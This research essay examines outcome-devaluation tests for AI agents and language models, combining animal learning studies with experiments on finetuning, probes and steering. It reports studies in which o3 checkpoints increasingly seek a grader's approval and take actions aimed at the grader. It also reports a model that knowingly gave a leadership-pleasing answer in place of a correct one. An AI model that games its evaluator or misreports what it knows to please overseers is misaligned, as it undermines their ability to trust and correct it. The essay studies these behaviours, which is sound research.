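This experiment differs from outcome devaluation because the outcome, the grader's approval, keeps its value. The documents change which action earns that approval, as if someone told the two-lever agent that its levers had swapped outcomes. They also describe the rewarded behaviour directly, so the model doesn't have to work out which action is no longer worth taking.

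A devaluation version of the experiment would keep the grader's preferences the same but make its approval useless. The documents could report that the company now discards the grader's scores, so they no longer affect any model. A model that sought approval only to avoid being modified would have no reason to keep seeking it, while one that valued approval for its own sake would still have a reason. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both kinds of model, and their experiment doesn't try to distinguish them.

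### Remembered when asked, unused in the task

A model that kept seeking approval in that version might simply have failed to recall the news. Højmark and colleagues found that models often answered direct questions about the implanted preferences correctly but didn't bring them up during tasks. All four o3 checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly when asked. But on ten of the sets of coding tasks, the early checkpoint mentioned an implanted preference only about 1 per cent of the time and the late one about 11 per cent, even in the fifth of runs with the longest reasoning.

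A model can act on a belief without mentioning it, so these figures probably understate how often beliefs affected behaviour. But in the promise task, Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote code to catch errors, whichever authority wanted it, and its reasoning mentioned the relevant documents in only about 1 per cent of runs. The lack of a difference between authorities in that task is therefore very weak evidence of whether the grader's preferences affect the model's behaviour.

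Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, call this the saliency problem and describe several remedies. Slocum and colleagues' recipe puts a special tag at the start of each document and mixes in ordinary web text to stop models from raising the claim in unrelated conversations. Removing both makes the claim come up more often. In several of their experiments, three passes through a smaller set of documents also worked better than one pass through a larger set.

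Writing documents closer to the test can also help. A model repairing a web service may not recall that "EU regulators prefer defensive programming", but it may recall a document about what regulators require of web service repairs. Putting the actual test prompts at the start of the training documents helped most, but it badly damaged some models' ability to hold a conversation.

For a devaluation test, the documents could describe the lever room as well as the tokens. This should make it easier for the model to recall the closure in that room, but the documents would still have to leave out the levers.

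The simpler remedies also have drawbacks. After document training, between 2 and 10 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's responses became incoherent partway through, and some of the trained models did worse on general benchmarks. Any retraining needs a control copy, which in this case should be trained on an equal number of documents about an unrelated topic.

Another approach is to count only the runs in which the model recalls the news. Højmark and colleagues repeated their analysis using only runs whose reasoning stated at least one implanted preference correctly and none incorrectly. The gap in favour of the grader still very probably grew between the early and late checkpoints. However, on each of the ten added sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's runs. It may also over-represent runs in which the model was already inclined to act on the preference, since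 that inclination could be why the model recalled it.

A model's training goal can distort its answers even to direct questions about what it has learned. The version trained to please OpenAI's leadership was trained on documents in which EU law prefers comprehensions and the leadership prefers loops. It recalled the leadership's preference nearly every time, but the EU's only 27 per cent of the time. In 18 per cent of the 312 answers about the EU that the researchers examined more closely, the model recalled both preferences correctly and then gave the leadership's, to please the leadership. When the researchers trained the same model on the EU documents alone, it answered correctly every time.

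An agent that wants tokens might learn from training that the shop has closed but still deny it. The experimenter would then conclude that the agent hadn't learned about the closure, when its denial was a result of the goal under study.

Some beliefs may also have less effect on tasks further from the training text. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that models trained on politically slanted conversations shifted less on questions further from the topics of those conversations, although the training still affected later tasks. If training on documents about a shop has a similar effect, a model might stop buying tokens long before it stops pressing a lever for them.

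### When one belief changes another

Højmark and colleagues first tried a simpler design, with documents about only one authority. It failed because their models changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For instance, the version trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents about an EU regulation that favours comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the regulation, so it wrote comprehensions.

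The researchers call this belief transfer. Some of it may be a side effect of training, since a weight update for one belief can alter others through the gradient overlap described earlier. But it can also be a sensible inference, since a model whose goals concern only users may infer that users like whatever the grader rewards.

The main experiment gives the authorities opposite preferences to show which one the model is following. If the documents say that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, a model that writes more comprehensions can't be doing it for the users. A reversed copy, with the two preferences swapped, rules out a general tendency to favor comprehensions. Documents about one authority may still be more convincing than those about another. This probably doesn't explain the growth in the gap, because when the researchers asked the early and late o3 checkpoints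 to rate how realistic the documents were, the late one gave slightly lower ratings for all the authorities.

Belief transfer could also bring back the problem of obedience that arises with news in a prompt, if the model infers that the person running the task no longer wants tokens. Opposed beliefs can separate the two reasons for stopping:

| Documents for each copy | If the model works for what tokens buy | If it works to please the person |
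|---|---|---|
| Tokens buy nothing, but the person still wants them | Stops | Continues |
| Tokens still buy food, but the person no longer wants them | Continues | Stops |

A model that keeps pressing the lever in both cases might value the tokens for their own sake, press out of habit, or fail to recall the documents. The experimenter should also keep the other lever's outcome equally useful and wanted in both cases.

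### The same facts in context and in weights

Højmark and colleagues also tried putting the authorities' preferences in the prompt, which would require far fewer resources. Both the early and late o3 checkpoints sided with the grader, but its lead over users and leadership no longer grew consistently during training. With the preferences in the user's message, the grader's lead over users rose from 56 to 69 percentage points, while its lead over leadership fell from 50 to 48. With the preferences in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

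The researchers think the prompt gives the wrong answer here, mainly because the late checkpoint reasons more about being evaluated. It also follows instructions less well in general. Their view is reasonable, but it rests partly on their expectation that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. Nobody knows the true aims of the o3 checkpoints, so the disagreement doesn't by itself show which method is right.

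The prompt results were fragile. Adding one line that labelled the task "subtle_bug" changed GPT-5.5's gaps in favour of the grader from 19 and 40 points to slightly below zero. Recall was also a problem when the preferences were stated in the prompt, as the o3 checkpoints often ignored them unless instructed to consider each authority.

One clear advantage of a prompt is that models can often use facts more flexibly when the facts are in context, as in the earlier example about Plato and Aristotle. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in the prompt or through finetuning. One dataset had 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director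 of *A Journey Through Time*". In the test, the model saw the description and had to choose the right name from four.

The model was nearly always right when it had the whole dataset in context, but almost always wrong after finetuning on it, with accuracy well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It kept choosing names that had appeared at the end of sentences during training.

The other experiments used made-up words, so the model couldn't rely on anything it already knew. In one, it was given 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Putting the comparisons in context still worked better than finetuning on them, but by a smaller margin. In another, the model was given pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and had to infer that all troff are yomp. Finetuning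 produced better-than-chance results here, but putting the statements in context worked much better.

The last kind of inference is close to what a devaluation test requires. The model has to combine "pressing left earns tokens" with "tokens buy nothing" and conclude that pressing left is pointless. If both facts are in its weights, it may be able to state each one but not combine them.

When Lampinen and colleagues trained the model on 2,200 documents about 110 related categories, finetuning alone did produce some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the documents supported the same answers. When the training data contained only one fact about a category, the model did poorly on inferences from that fact with either method. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in context because the model performed worse with longer contexts.

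They could close most of the difference by having a language model read the training data, write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and add these to the data before finetuning. This often worked better than giving the model the information in context. Synthetic document finetuning similarly expands a description into thousands of documents that describe its consequences, which may help explain why models generalize further from them than from single sentences. In a devaluation test, though, the experimenter has to remove any statement that there is no longer any point in pressing left, because otherwise the model writing the documents has already made the inference that the trained model was supposed to make.

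Later work doesn't support a general rule that learning from context is better than finetuning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that earlier comparisons conflict partly because they gave the two methods unequal data or stopped finetuning too early. They taught 18 open models artificial languages defined by exact grammars, using the same examples for both methods. They tested whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than similar ungrammatical ones. Finetuning did better on new strings from the same language, and the methods did equally well on different languages. In-context results also varied much more between models. But recognising a grammar doesn't require combining separate facts, so these results don't contradict those on reversals.

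Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, compare the two methods by how much each improves a model's predictions. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1/8 to 1/2, the model has gained log₂(4), or 2 bits. They prove that the average gain has the same three parts for both methods:

gain = information stored about the question + correction of general expectations − decoding loss

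The middle term covers improvements that any suitable text could produce, such as learning the answer format. The decoding loss is how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible predictions from what it has stored. Whether a trained model or one that learns in context does better depends on the data. When both had 128 example wing designs, the trained model predicted air pressure on the wings better in every run. With 32 designs, the model that learned in context did better in two runs out of three.

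The formula distinguishes two failures that produce the same result in a lever test. In the first, document training never stored the closure in the weights. In the second, the model can report the closure when asked, so the weights do contain it, but the information is lost in decoding when the model chooses a lever.

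## Comparing the routes on one agent

Agents that work in very different ways can press the left lever equally often after a devaluation. The same agent can also press it 5 times or 50, depending on which route the devaluation information takes. Delivering the same devaluation by all three routes reveals some of these differences.

Take the two levers again. Left earns A and right earns B. Both outcomes start out worth 1, and then A drops to 0. The agent must press one lever or the other. After the devaluation, the experimenter makes 100 copies of the agent and records only the first press of each, so extinction can't affect the result. Suppose every agent turns values into presses by the same rule:

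left presses out of 100 = 100 / (1 + e^(3 × (value of right − value of left)))

The 3 is an arbitrary setting for how strongly the agent favours the better lever. When the levers are worth the same, the rule gives 50 left presses. When left is worth 0 and right is worth 1, it gives 100 / (1 + 20.1), or about 5. Chance would typically move a count of 50 by about 5 and a count of 5 by about 2.

The news takes a different form on each route:

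- Observations: with the levers gone, A arrives several times with a reward of 0 and B with a reward of 1, and the agent receives these rewards as inputs. A language model reads a notice that A is worthless.
- Goal input: the experimenter changes the entry for A from 1 to 0. For a language model, the user says that A is no longer wanted.
- Weight update: the experimenter trains the agent on the same deliveries, without the levers, until it has learned A's new value, and then freezes it again. A language model trains on documents about the change.

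### Five agents

The policy trained on one fixed reward stores a value for each lever and has no memory. Free deliveries leave both stored values at 1, so the policy presses left 50 times. The goal-input route also leaves it at 50, because it has no goal input to change. Further training on A can change the lever's value only by accident. In the earlier example of the golden token and the brass-handled lever, that value fell from 1 to 0.5, which gives 100 / (1 + e^1.5), or 18 presses. The same accident could happen to any agent here, but the table shows it only for this one.

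The lookup policy stores a separate pair of lever values for each goal signal. If it trained with the levers under the signal "A is worth 0, B is worth 1", it presses left 5 times when that signal returns. If the signal never appeared in the lever room during training, the number of left presses is arbitrary and varies between networks. It averages 50 over many networks if half of them trained with the levers' outcomes swapped. Free deliveries and retraining on A don't change the stored pairs.

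The successor-feature agent and the planner both combine what a lever produces with the value of that outcome. They can keep that value in memory, in the goal input or in the weights. For each route, the table assumes a version that keeps the value where the devaluation information arrives. Any other version would stay at 50.

For the language model, suppose it uses the news in a fraction u of its choices and otherwise presses as before:

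left presses out of 100 = 5u + 50(1 − u)

If u is 0.8, the model presses left 14 times. In the coding tasks of Højmark and colleagues, the late o3 checkpoint mentioned an implanted preference about 11 per cent of the time. If a document-trained model used the news that rarely, it would press left 45 times, and 100 copies would be too few to distinguish this from the 50 presses expected when u is 0.

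| Agent | Observations | Goal signal seen with the levers in training | Goal signal new to the levers | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one fixed reward | 50 | 50 (no such input) | 50 (no such input) | 50, or 18 by accident |
| Lookup policy with a goal input | 50 | 5 | 50 on average | 50 |
| Successor-feature agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Planner with a world model | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
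| Language model | 5 to 50 | 5 if it obeys | 5 if it obeys | 5 to 50 |

### Which agents the comparison separates

With a familiar goal signal, the lookup policy, the successor-feature agent and the planner all press left about 5 times. An experimenter who used only this route could conclude that all three act on what the levers produce. Sending the devaluation information through observations as well distinguishes the lookup policy from the other two, because the lookup policy goes back to pressing left 50 times.

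But a planner that takes its outcome values only from the goal input also presses left 50 times after free deliveries, because the deliveries don't change those values. Its results match the lookup policy's on every route except a goal signal not previously used with the levers. So a difference between routes can come from how the agent chooses or from where it can receive devaluation information.

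No route in the table distinguishes the successor-feature agent from the planner. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues simulated both in mazes in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017). Their successor-feature agent stored predictions of which places it would visit. After they had repeatedly placed it where there was now a reward, without letting it walk there, it took the shortest path from the start on the first test. But when a barrier closed a corridor, the agent learned beside the barrier that the way was shut, and its predictions for earlier places didn't change. From the start it would still have walked towards the barrier, whereas a full planner took the detour.

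The levers allow a similar test. Suppose the left lever opens a red room containing A, and the right lever opens a blue room containing B. After training, the experimenter swaps A and B, puts the agent directly into each room, and then devalues A. The planner works out that the left lever leads to the red room, which now holds B, and presses left 95 times. The successor-feature agent still predicts A after a left press and presses left 5 times. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* draws a similar distinction for behavioural therapy. Its successor-representation account predicts that a change in reward will immediately affect well-practised sequences of responses, but not recently altered ones.

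The agent has to take this test immediately. Russek and colleagues also describe a version that corrects its stored predictions by replaying old experience while it isn't acting. That version could pass if it had time for the replay before the test.

The original two-lever task is also too short to rule out some simpler agents. Russek and colleagues gave a model-free agent one step of look-ahead, and it still failed in the maze, where the reward was many steps away. In the lever task, one step leads from the press to A, so this agent would pass. In their simulations, capable agents failed a task under some settings, but incapable agents did not pass under any. If the task is long enough, a pass therefore rules out more explanations than a failure does.

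### Uptake checks for a network

After free deliveries, the experimenter can place A and B in front of a copy of the agent and record which one it takes first. The check should end before the copy receives any reward, because an agent that learns within an episode could otherwise discover A's new value during the check, as a rat does by tasting. The same check works for a goal input if the signal stays in place and the levers are out of sight. It is useful there because the experimenter knows what the signal is but not whether the network uses it.

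Asking people directly is often enough to check whether an outcome has lost value for them. In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, 14 participants rated a food (chocolate or tomato) as less pleasant after the experimenters devalued it. They also became less likely to choose the picture that had led to that food, while their other choices did not change significantly.

An experimenter can also question a language model about the news, but the model may know the answer and not use it. Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of the news can miss influence that the model doesn't write down. In one set of tests by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about their grader in 30 to 32 per cent of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so counting only explicit mentions would have missed some of the grader's influence.

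After a weight update, the experimenter may be able to read the value that the network assigns to A. Some agents have a separate reward predictor for this purpose, like the one in DreamerV2. In a language model, the experimenter has to find the value first. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had two models choose between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to give each task a score. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to predict the scores:

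predicted score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activity values at the end of the task's text, and w and b are numbers fitted to 4,000 tasks. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. When a prompt stated a preference, such as "you adore cheese", the change in the probe's score for cheese tasks closely matched the change in the model's choices.

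For a devaluation, the experimenter could fit such a probe to choices unrelated to the levers, then compare its scores for A and B before and after the news. A drop for A alone would suggest uptake. It would be safer to read the score at a neutral mention of A, because the same probe also gave different scores to true and false statements. After the news, "A buys food" is false, so a low score for that sentence might have nothing to do with how much the model values A.

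*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports individual "value neurons" whose activity predicts the expected reward from the model's current state. These neurons might provide another measurement, but the expected value of a state differs from the value of one outcome.

### Uptake and responding together

An uptake check and a lever test can give four combinations of results:

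| Has the agent registered the news? | Left presses | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Fall | It was pressing left at least partly for what A was worth |
| Yes | Persist | It pursues A for itself, it has a lookup response, or it doesn't use the news at the lever |
| No | Fall | The procedure affected the lever directly, or the check missed the uptake |
| No | Persist | Almost anything, including a planner that still thinks A is valuable |

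Only uptake combined with persistence supports the claim that the agent pursues A for itself, and even that does not establish it, because a lookup response gives the same result. If presses fall after uptake, A's worth was at least part of the reason for pressing, unless the agent could have memorised the response, as the lookup policy does. Without uptake, the agent may be pressing because it still expects A to be useful.

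What counts as uptake depends on the question. Suppose A is a token that buys food from a shop, and the shop has closed. An agent that has come to want tokens for themselves will choose A over B in the free choice, even if it knows the shop has closed. The uptake check will come out negative, and the experimenter will discard the agent the experiment was meant to find.

To avoid this, the experimenter should check whether the agent has registered the closure. One way is to make it hungry, give it a pile of tokens and see whether it still takes them to the shop. Probes might also help. Arghal and colleagues used them to decode a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the agent and the goal, from their language model's internal activity. They then compared the model's moves with this map and found them broadly consistent.

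Once the experimenter knows that the agent has registered the closure, the free choice becomes evidence about its goal. An agent that wants tokens for their own sake should take them wherever they are, whereas one with only a lookup response to the lever has no reason to prefer a token lying on the floor. But an agent could also have a second lookup response to the sight of tokens, so moving them to a new lever is still a stronger test.

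The rats in *Stimulus control of habits* showed uptake and persistence, but they didn't want the pellets for their own sake. One signal meant that the left lever would deliver sucrose pellets, and another meant that the right lever would deliver the same pellets. After three pairings of the pellets with illness, the rats ate far fewer than controls did. In extinction, they still pressed as often as controls and mostly chose the lever that matched the current signal. Their choice of lever suggests that they weren't just confused, because confused rats would also have ignored the devaluation but probably wouldn't have kept matching levers to signals.

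### Whether the check measures the value that controls the lever

An uptake check may measure a different part of the agent from the one that controls the lever. If so, a positive result doesn't show that the devaluation information was available to the part that controls the lever.

Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct opioid circuits determine the palatability and the desirability of rewarding events*, trained rats that had gone only two hours without food to work for sucrose. Some of the rats then drank sucrose after 23 hours without food. Drinking it while this hungry normally makes rats lick faster and, in a later test, work harder for it. Before this drink, the experimenters put naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, into one of three brain regions.

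| Where the drug went | Licked faster when hungrier? | Later worked harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens shell | No | Yes |
| Ventral pallidum | No | Yes |
| Basolateral amygdala | Yes | No |

Using licking as the uptake check would have led to the wrong conclusion for all three regions. Rats that had learned to work harder would have seemed not to register the sucrose's higher value, and rats that had not learned to do so would have seemed to register it.

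Storing a new value and retrieving it for a choice are also separate steps. Parkes and Balleine (2013), in *Incentive memory*, let rats eat their fill of one of two foods and then tested them in extinction. They injected a drug that blocks a type of glutamate receptor into one of two brain regions, either before or after the meal. In the basolateral amygdala, the drug disrupted the devaluation effect only when given before the meal. In the insular cortex, it disrupted the effect at either time. They concluded that the amygdala stores the new value and the insular cortex retrieves it. A network can have similar divisions, for example between DreamerV3's world model and its actor.

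One reply is to include a second action that earns A. In another experiment from *Stimulus control of habits*, one of the two signals became unreliable late in training, so that pressing its lever earned pellets during only half of the signal's appearances. In extinction, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed that lever less than controls did, but they pressed as much as controls under the reliable signal. Both levers had earned the same pellets, so the rats could evidently use the new value to control their pressing, and the reliable signal somehow prevented this. An experimenter could likewise train a network on two actions that earn A, one of them in more varied conditions. If the agent performs that action less after receiving the devaluation information, the information has reached a part of the network that controls action.

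The experimenter can also change the measured value directly and see whether the agent's choices change. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to its activity while it processed one task and subtracting it while it processed the other. From the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive, the probability that the model chose the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99, counting only trials in which it made a choice. Random directions of the same strength had no effect. When they steered the model on only one of two harmless tasks, strong enough negative steering made it reliably avoid that task, while positive steering did little. Negative steering on one task is close to a devaluation, because it makes that option worse and leaves the other alone.

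In the lever task, the experimenter would lower the value of A at a passage that mentions A but not the levers, then count left presses. If left presses fall, the value that the probe measures can influence the lever choice. If they don't, the uptake check may have measured something that the choice doesn't depend on.

The choice of direction and layer matters too. Berg and Kaiser found no robust hidden effect in Gemma-3-27B, the same model in which Gilg and colleagues could control nearly every choice. Berg and Kaiser took their direction from passages about feelings and steered at layer 31 of 62. Gilg and colleagues took theirs from choices and found that steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. Either difference could explain why the results differ. Even within Gilg and colleagues' work, the probe predicted preferences best at layer 32 but steered them best at layer 23.

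Steering shows only that a value can affect the lever choice. The news might have changed the value too little to affect the choice. The experimenter should steer by about as much as the news changed the probe's score.

### Schulz and Scheuber's proposed experiment

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour. People may continue a harmful action because they poorly understand which action produces which outcome, or because their habits are too strong. They cite a 2011 study in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy participants did, but knew less about which outcome each response earned. The patients were also more likely to keep responding for outcomes that the experimenters had told them were worthless.

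In the machine version, an agent learns from rewards to respond to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by silently cutting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by announcing that it is worthless, and tests the copies without feedback.

If weak knowledge of outcomes causes the persistence, both copies should keep responding, and both should do badly when tested on which outcome each response earns. If excessive habit causes it, only the copy with long training should keep responding, and its knowledge of outcomes should be intact. Silencing the pathway from cue to response should restore sensitivity to devaluation only if habit is the cause.

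A statement that an outcome has been devalued reaches the agent through observations. A silent change arrives through observations if the agent is frozen and receives its rewards as inputs, and through a weight update if the agent is still learning. The silent phase has to leave out the response being tested, or it becomes a rewarded test. If an agent stops responding after the statement but not after the silent change, it may be treating the statement as an instruction or may not have registered the silent change. A free choice between outcomes after the silent phase would help distinguish these explanations.

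Schulz and Scheuber also recommend a control copy with the same history except for the feature under study. In the lever example, one copy would earn A by pressing left. The control copy would make the same presses and receive the same number of As, but at times unrelated to its presses. If devaluing A through retraining reduces left presses equally in both copies, the connection between the lever and A can't be the reason for the reduction.

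### What the told copy reveals

Retraining leaves no text that another model could use to forecast the result, so Schulz and Scheuber replace the forecast with a *told copy*. This is the model as it was before retraining. It is not trained further, but its context contains the training examples or a written account of the training history throughout the test.

Suppose a language model has earned A from the left lever over thousands of episodes. After reading that A is worthless, it still presses left 45 times out of 100. The told copy reads an account of those episodes instead of training on them, then reads the same notice and presses left 6 times out of 100. The account wasn't enough to produce the persistence, so training has probably added something else to the weights, perhaps a strong response to the lever. If the told copy also pressed left 45 times, the trained model might just be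 behaving the way habits are described in text.

The result is less informative if both models choose left less often. The told copy could infer from the text that left earns A and that A is worthless. The trained model may have learned from experience that left earns A, but its behaviour would not be evidence that training had done more than a description could.

A difference between the two models is informative only if the told copy can use such a description at all, so the experimenter first has to check this on a separate task. For example, the o3 checkpoints in the prompt experiments of Højmark and colleagues were much like told copies, and their results differed from those of document training. But the checkpoints often ignored the preferences in the prompt, so the difference doesn't show that the documents added anything beyond the facts.

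Even if a told copy passes this check, text in context and training can affect a model differently when they carry the same information, so a difference between the told and trained copies is weaker evidence than a failed forecast. Training can also strengthen a character that the model already knows from text, such as someone who stubbornly sticks to habits. Schulz and Scheuber suggest testing for this by telling another copy to play that character. None of the 43 studies they audited had used a told copy.

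A match between the trained model and its told copy also doesn't show that the same process produced both results. In Olsson and Phelps's fear study of people, mentioned earlier, all three groups showed a rise in skin conductance, a sign of slight sweating, while the face was visible. *Social modulation of decision-making* reports that when the experimenters masked the face, this reaction disappeared in the people who had only been told about the shocks. An experiment that used only visible faces would not have revealed this difference.

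An experimenter could look for similar differences between a trained model and its told copy by having both press a lever without writing any reasoning first. If the told copy depends on working through the account in its context, it might return to about 50 left presses while the trained model stays at 5, even though the two looked the same in the first test.
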